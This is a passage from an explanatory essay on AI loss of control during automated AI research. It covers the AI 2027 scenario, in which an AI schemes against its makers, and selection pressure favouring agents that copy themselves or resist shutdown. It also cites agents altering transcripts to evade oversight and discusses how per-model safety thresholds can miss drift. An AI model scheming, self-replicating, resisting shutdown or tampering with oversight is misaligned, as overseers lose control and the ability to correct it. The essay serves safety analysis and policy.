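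*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, follows this order. A company called OpenBrain uses each generation of its AI to build the next. An early generation mostly has the goals its makers intended. The next has somewhat different goals but doesn't work against the company. Agent-4, a later generation, does most of the research, works against its makers and plans to give its successor goals that suit Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. An older model helps the staff find evidence of this. In one ending, the company continues anyway and humanity loses control for good. In the other, it shuts Agent-4 down, goes back to older models and builds successors whose reasoning people can read.

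In both endings the staff notice the fault in time. The endings differ in whether the staff act on uncertain evidence while a rival country is close behind. Because the scenario is fiction, it can't show how likely any of this is, but it does show that people can notice a fault without correcting it. Before it has a valuable system to lose, a company might prepare by deciding what evidence would make it stop.

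There is no public evidence of a system that drifted over many cycles and then defended its new goals. The Hugging Face agents' attempt to alter their transcripts is a worrying sign that agents will interfere with oversight, but it doesn't show that those agents were protecting a long-term goal, because an agent might also alter a transcript to get a better score.

### When hard-to-stop variants spread

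Suppose an operator runs 1,000 variants of an agent, and 1% of them are hard to stop, perhaps because they start copies of themselves on machines that the operator doesn't check. Every week the operator tries to shut down half of the agents to save money. This works on ordinary variants, but 90% of the hard-to-stop ones survive. The operator then fills the empty places with copies of the survivors. The odds that a given agent is hard to stop grow each week by a factor of

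$$\frac{0.9}{0.5} = 1.8$$

After eight weeks, more than half of the agents are hard to stop. This can happen without any of them wanting to survive, much as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics.

The outcome depends on where the replacements come from. If the operator uses copies of the original mixture, in which 1% are hard to stop, the share of hard-to-stop agents levels off at about 5%. If the operator also checks why some agents survived and removes them, the share can fall to zero. Such selection is therefore a serious problem mainly where nobody controls the copying. Chan and colleagues describe such a case, in which more capable systems keep running outside their operators' infrastructure and form networks that are difficult to contain.

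A variant can also be hard to stop because people depend on it. A company can switch off an experimental agent in a minute, but may hesitate to switch off one that runs payroll for 10,000 employees. Over time, the agents that would be most disruptive to remove will tend to survive budget cuts and safety reviews. This can happen without any agent escaping or secretly copying itself, and the operator may encourage it by rewarding teams whose agents become indispensable. A fairly effective remedy is to keep another way to run the payroll and practise switching to it.

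### How much harm would follow?

Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) defines loss of control as a scenario in which people no longer have control over an AI system and its impacts, and it names the automation of AI research as one leading route. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes degrees of severity. A *deviation*, the mildest, causes some harm or inconvenience, but too little to count as a national-level event. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent.

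Most of the failures in the experiments would be deviations at worst. An agent that reveals a patient's postcode or grants an unreasonable refund has done harm that people can find and limit. Drift may also make a system less capable, because a process that damages one property may damage others. In the self-distillation experiments, models that trained for long enough eventually wrote gibberish, which made them too incapable to cause a loss of control.

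Operators test for ability and discard versions that lose it. The system that remains is more capable, but properties the tests didn't measure may have changed along the way. For example, the models trained on "Excellent" lost most of their refusals but got no worse at mathematics.

The same amount of drift also does more harm in a system that acts more often or whose actions have greater effects. An agent that bypasses a check in one action out of 1,000 does so once a day if it takes 1,000 actions a day, and 1,000 times a day if it takes a million. Each bypass is also more serious if it affects a power station instead of a practice exercise. In its first weeks in one security project, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. This was useful work, but a system with that ability could do great damage if it began acting without permission.

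Harm in the physical world may come more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely at first in narrow areas where results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. Chan and colleagues note that even a generally superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments and specialised materials. In cybersecurity, defenders could use AI as quickly as attackers. In biology they probably couldn't, because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

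So the step from drift to serious harm depends heavily on what the system can reach. A company that lets an agent improve itself on machines with no outside connection has weakened this premise even if it can't prevent or detect the drift. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring such isolation for some evaluations and uses of AI that does AI research. The Hugging Face case shows that isolation can fail, since OpenAI had also meant those agents to work apart from one another.

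### What developers have committed to

In its most direct statement about slowing down, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow or temporarily pause development if other leading developers did the same and there were systems to verify that they had. No such systems exist yet. The company promises to do research towards them, but acknowledges that earlier arms-control arrangements took decades to build.

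Its policy threshold for automated research, described earlier, concerns how fast models improve, whether or not they stay honest. A company's models can therefore become a little less honest every month without the company crossing the threshold. Crossing it is still a useful signal that safety reviews may need to happen more often.

OpenAI's main safety policy is its Preparedness Framework. In an announcement of 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation for managing the most serious risks and said it included internal practices beyond what the law requires. The company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* the same day to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. According to that document, OpenAI assesses risks from models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, the risk that models used internally will get around oversight.

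The internal cases matter most for self-improvement, because a company uses its research agents itself before anyone outside sees what they have built. But a rule that covers these cases can still miss drift. Suppose a framework allows a model to evade oversight in at most 2% of tests. Ten models in a row could pass with rates of 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.6%, up to 2%. Every assessment would be correct, but the tenth model would evade oversight ten times as often as the first. To catch this, the framework would have to require a comparison with a fixed earlier version and set a limit on the total change.

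A safety case could include such a comparison. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a self-modifying system, an argument about today's version stops being valid when the next change is accepted, unless it also covers which changes the system may make and what happens if a later version fails a test. Manufacturers provide something similar in the FDA's predetermined change control plans. If a developer had to renew its safety case before continuing a long training run, someone would have a regular occasion to compare the current version with the first. The renewals would be of little use if each one considered only what had changed since the last.

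Chan and colleagues find that current reporting requirements either don't adequately cover AI companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what the companies must report. They propose that governments consider requiring information on how much research AI does, how fast models are improving, how people oversee the agents and what incidents occur. They also suggest placing outside auditors inside companies and limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Such a limit would give reviewers more time per cycle. Their reporting list doesn't include how each new model scores against a fixed earlier one on honesty, acceptance of correction or respect for permissions. Companies that keep their old models could add those results with modest effort, and an auditor could rerun some of the tests.
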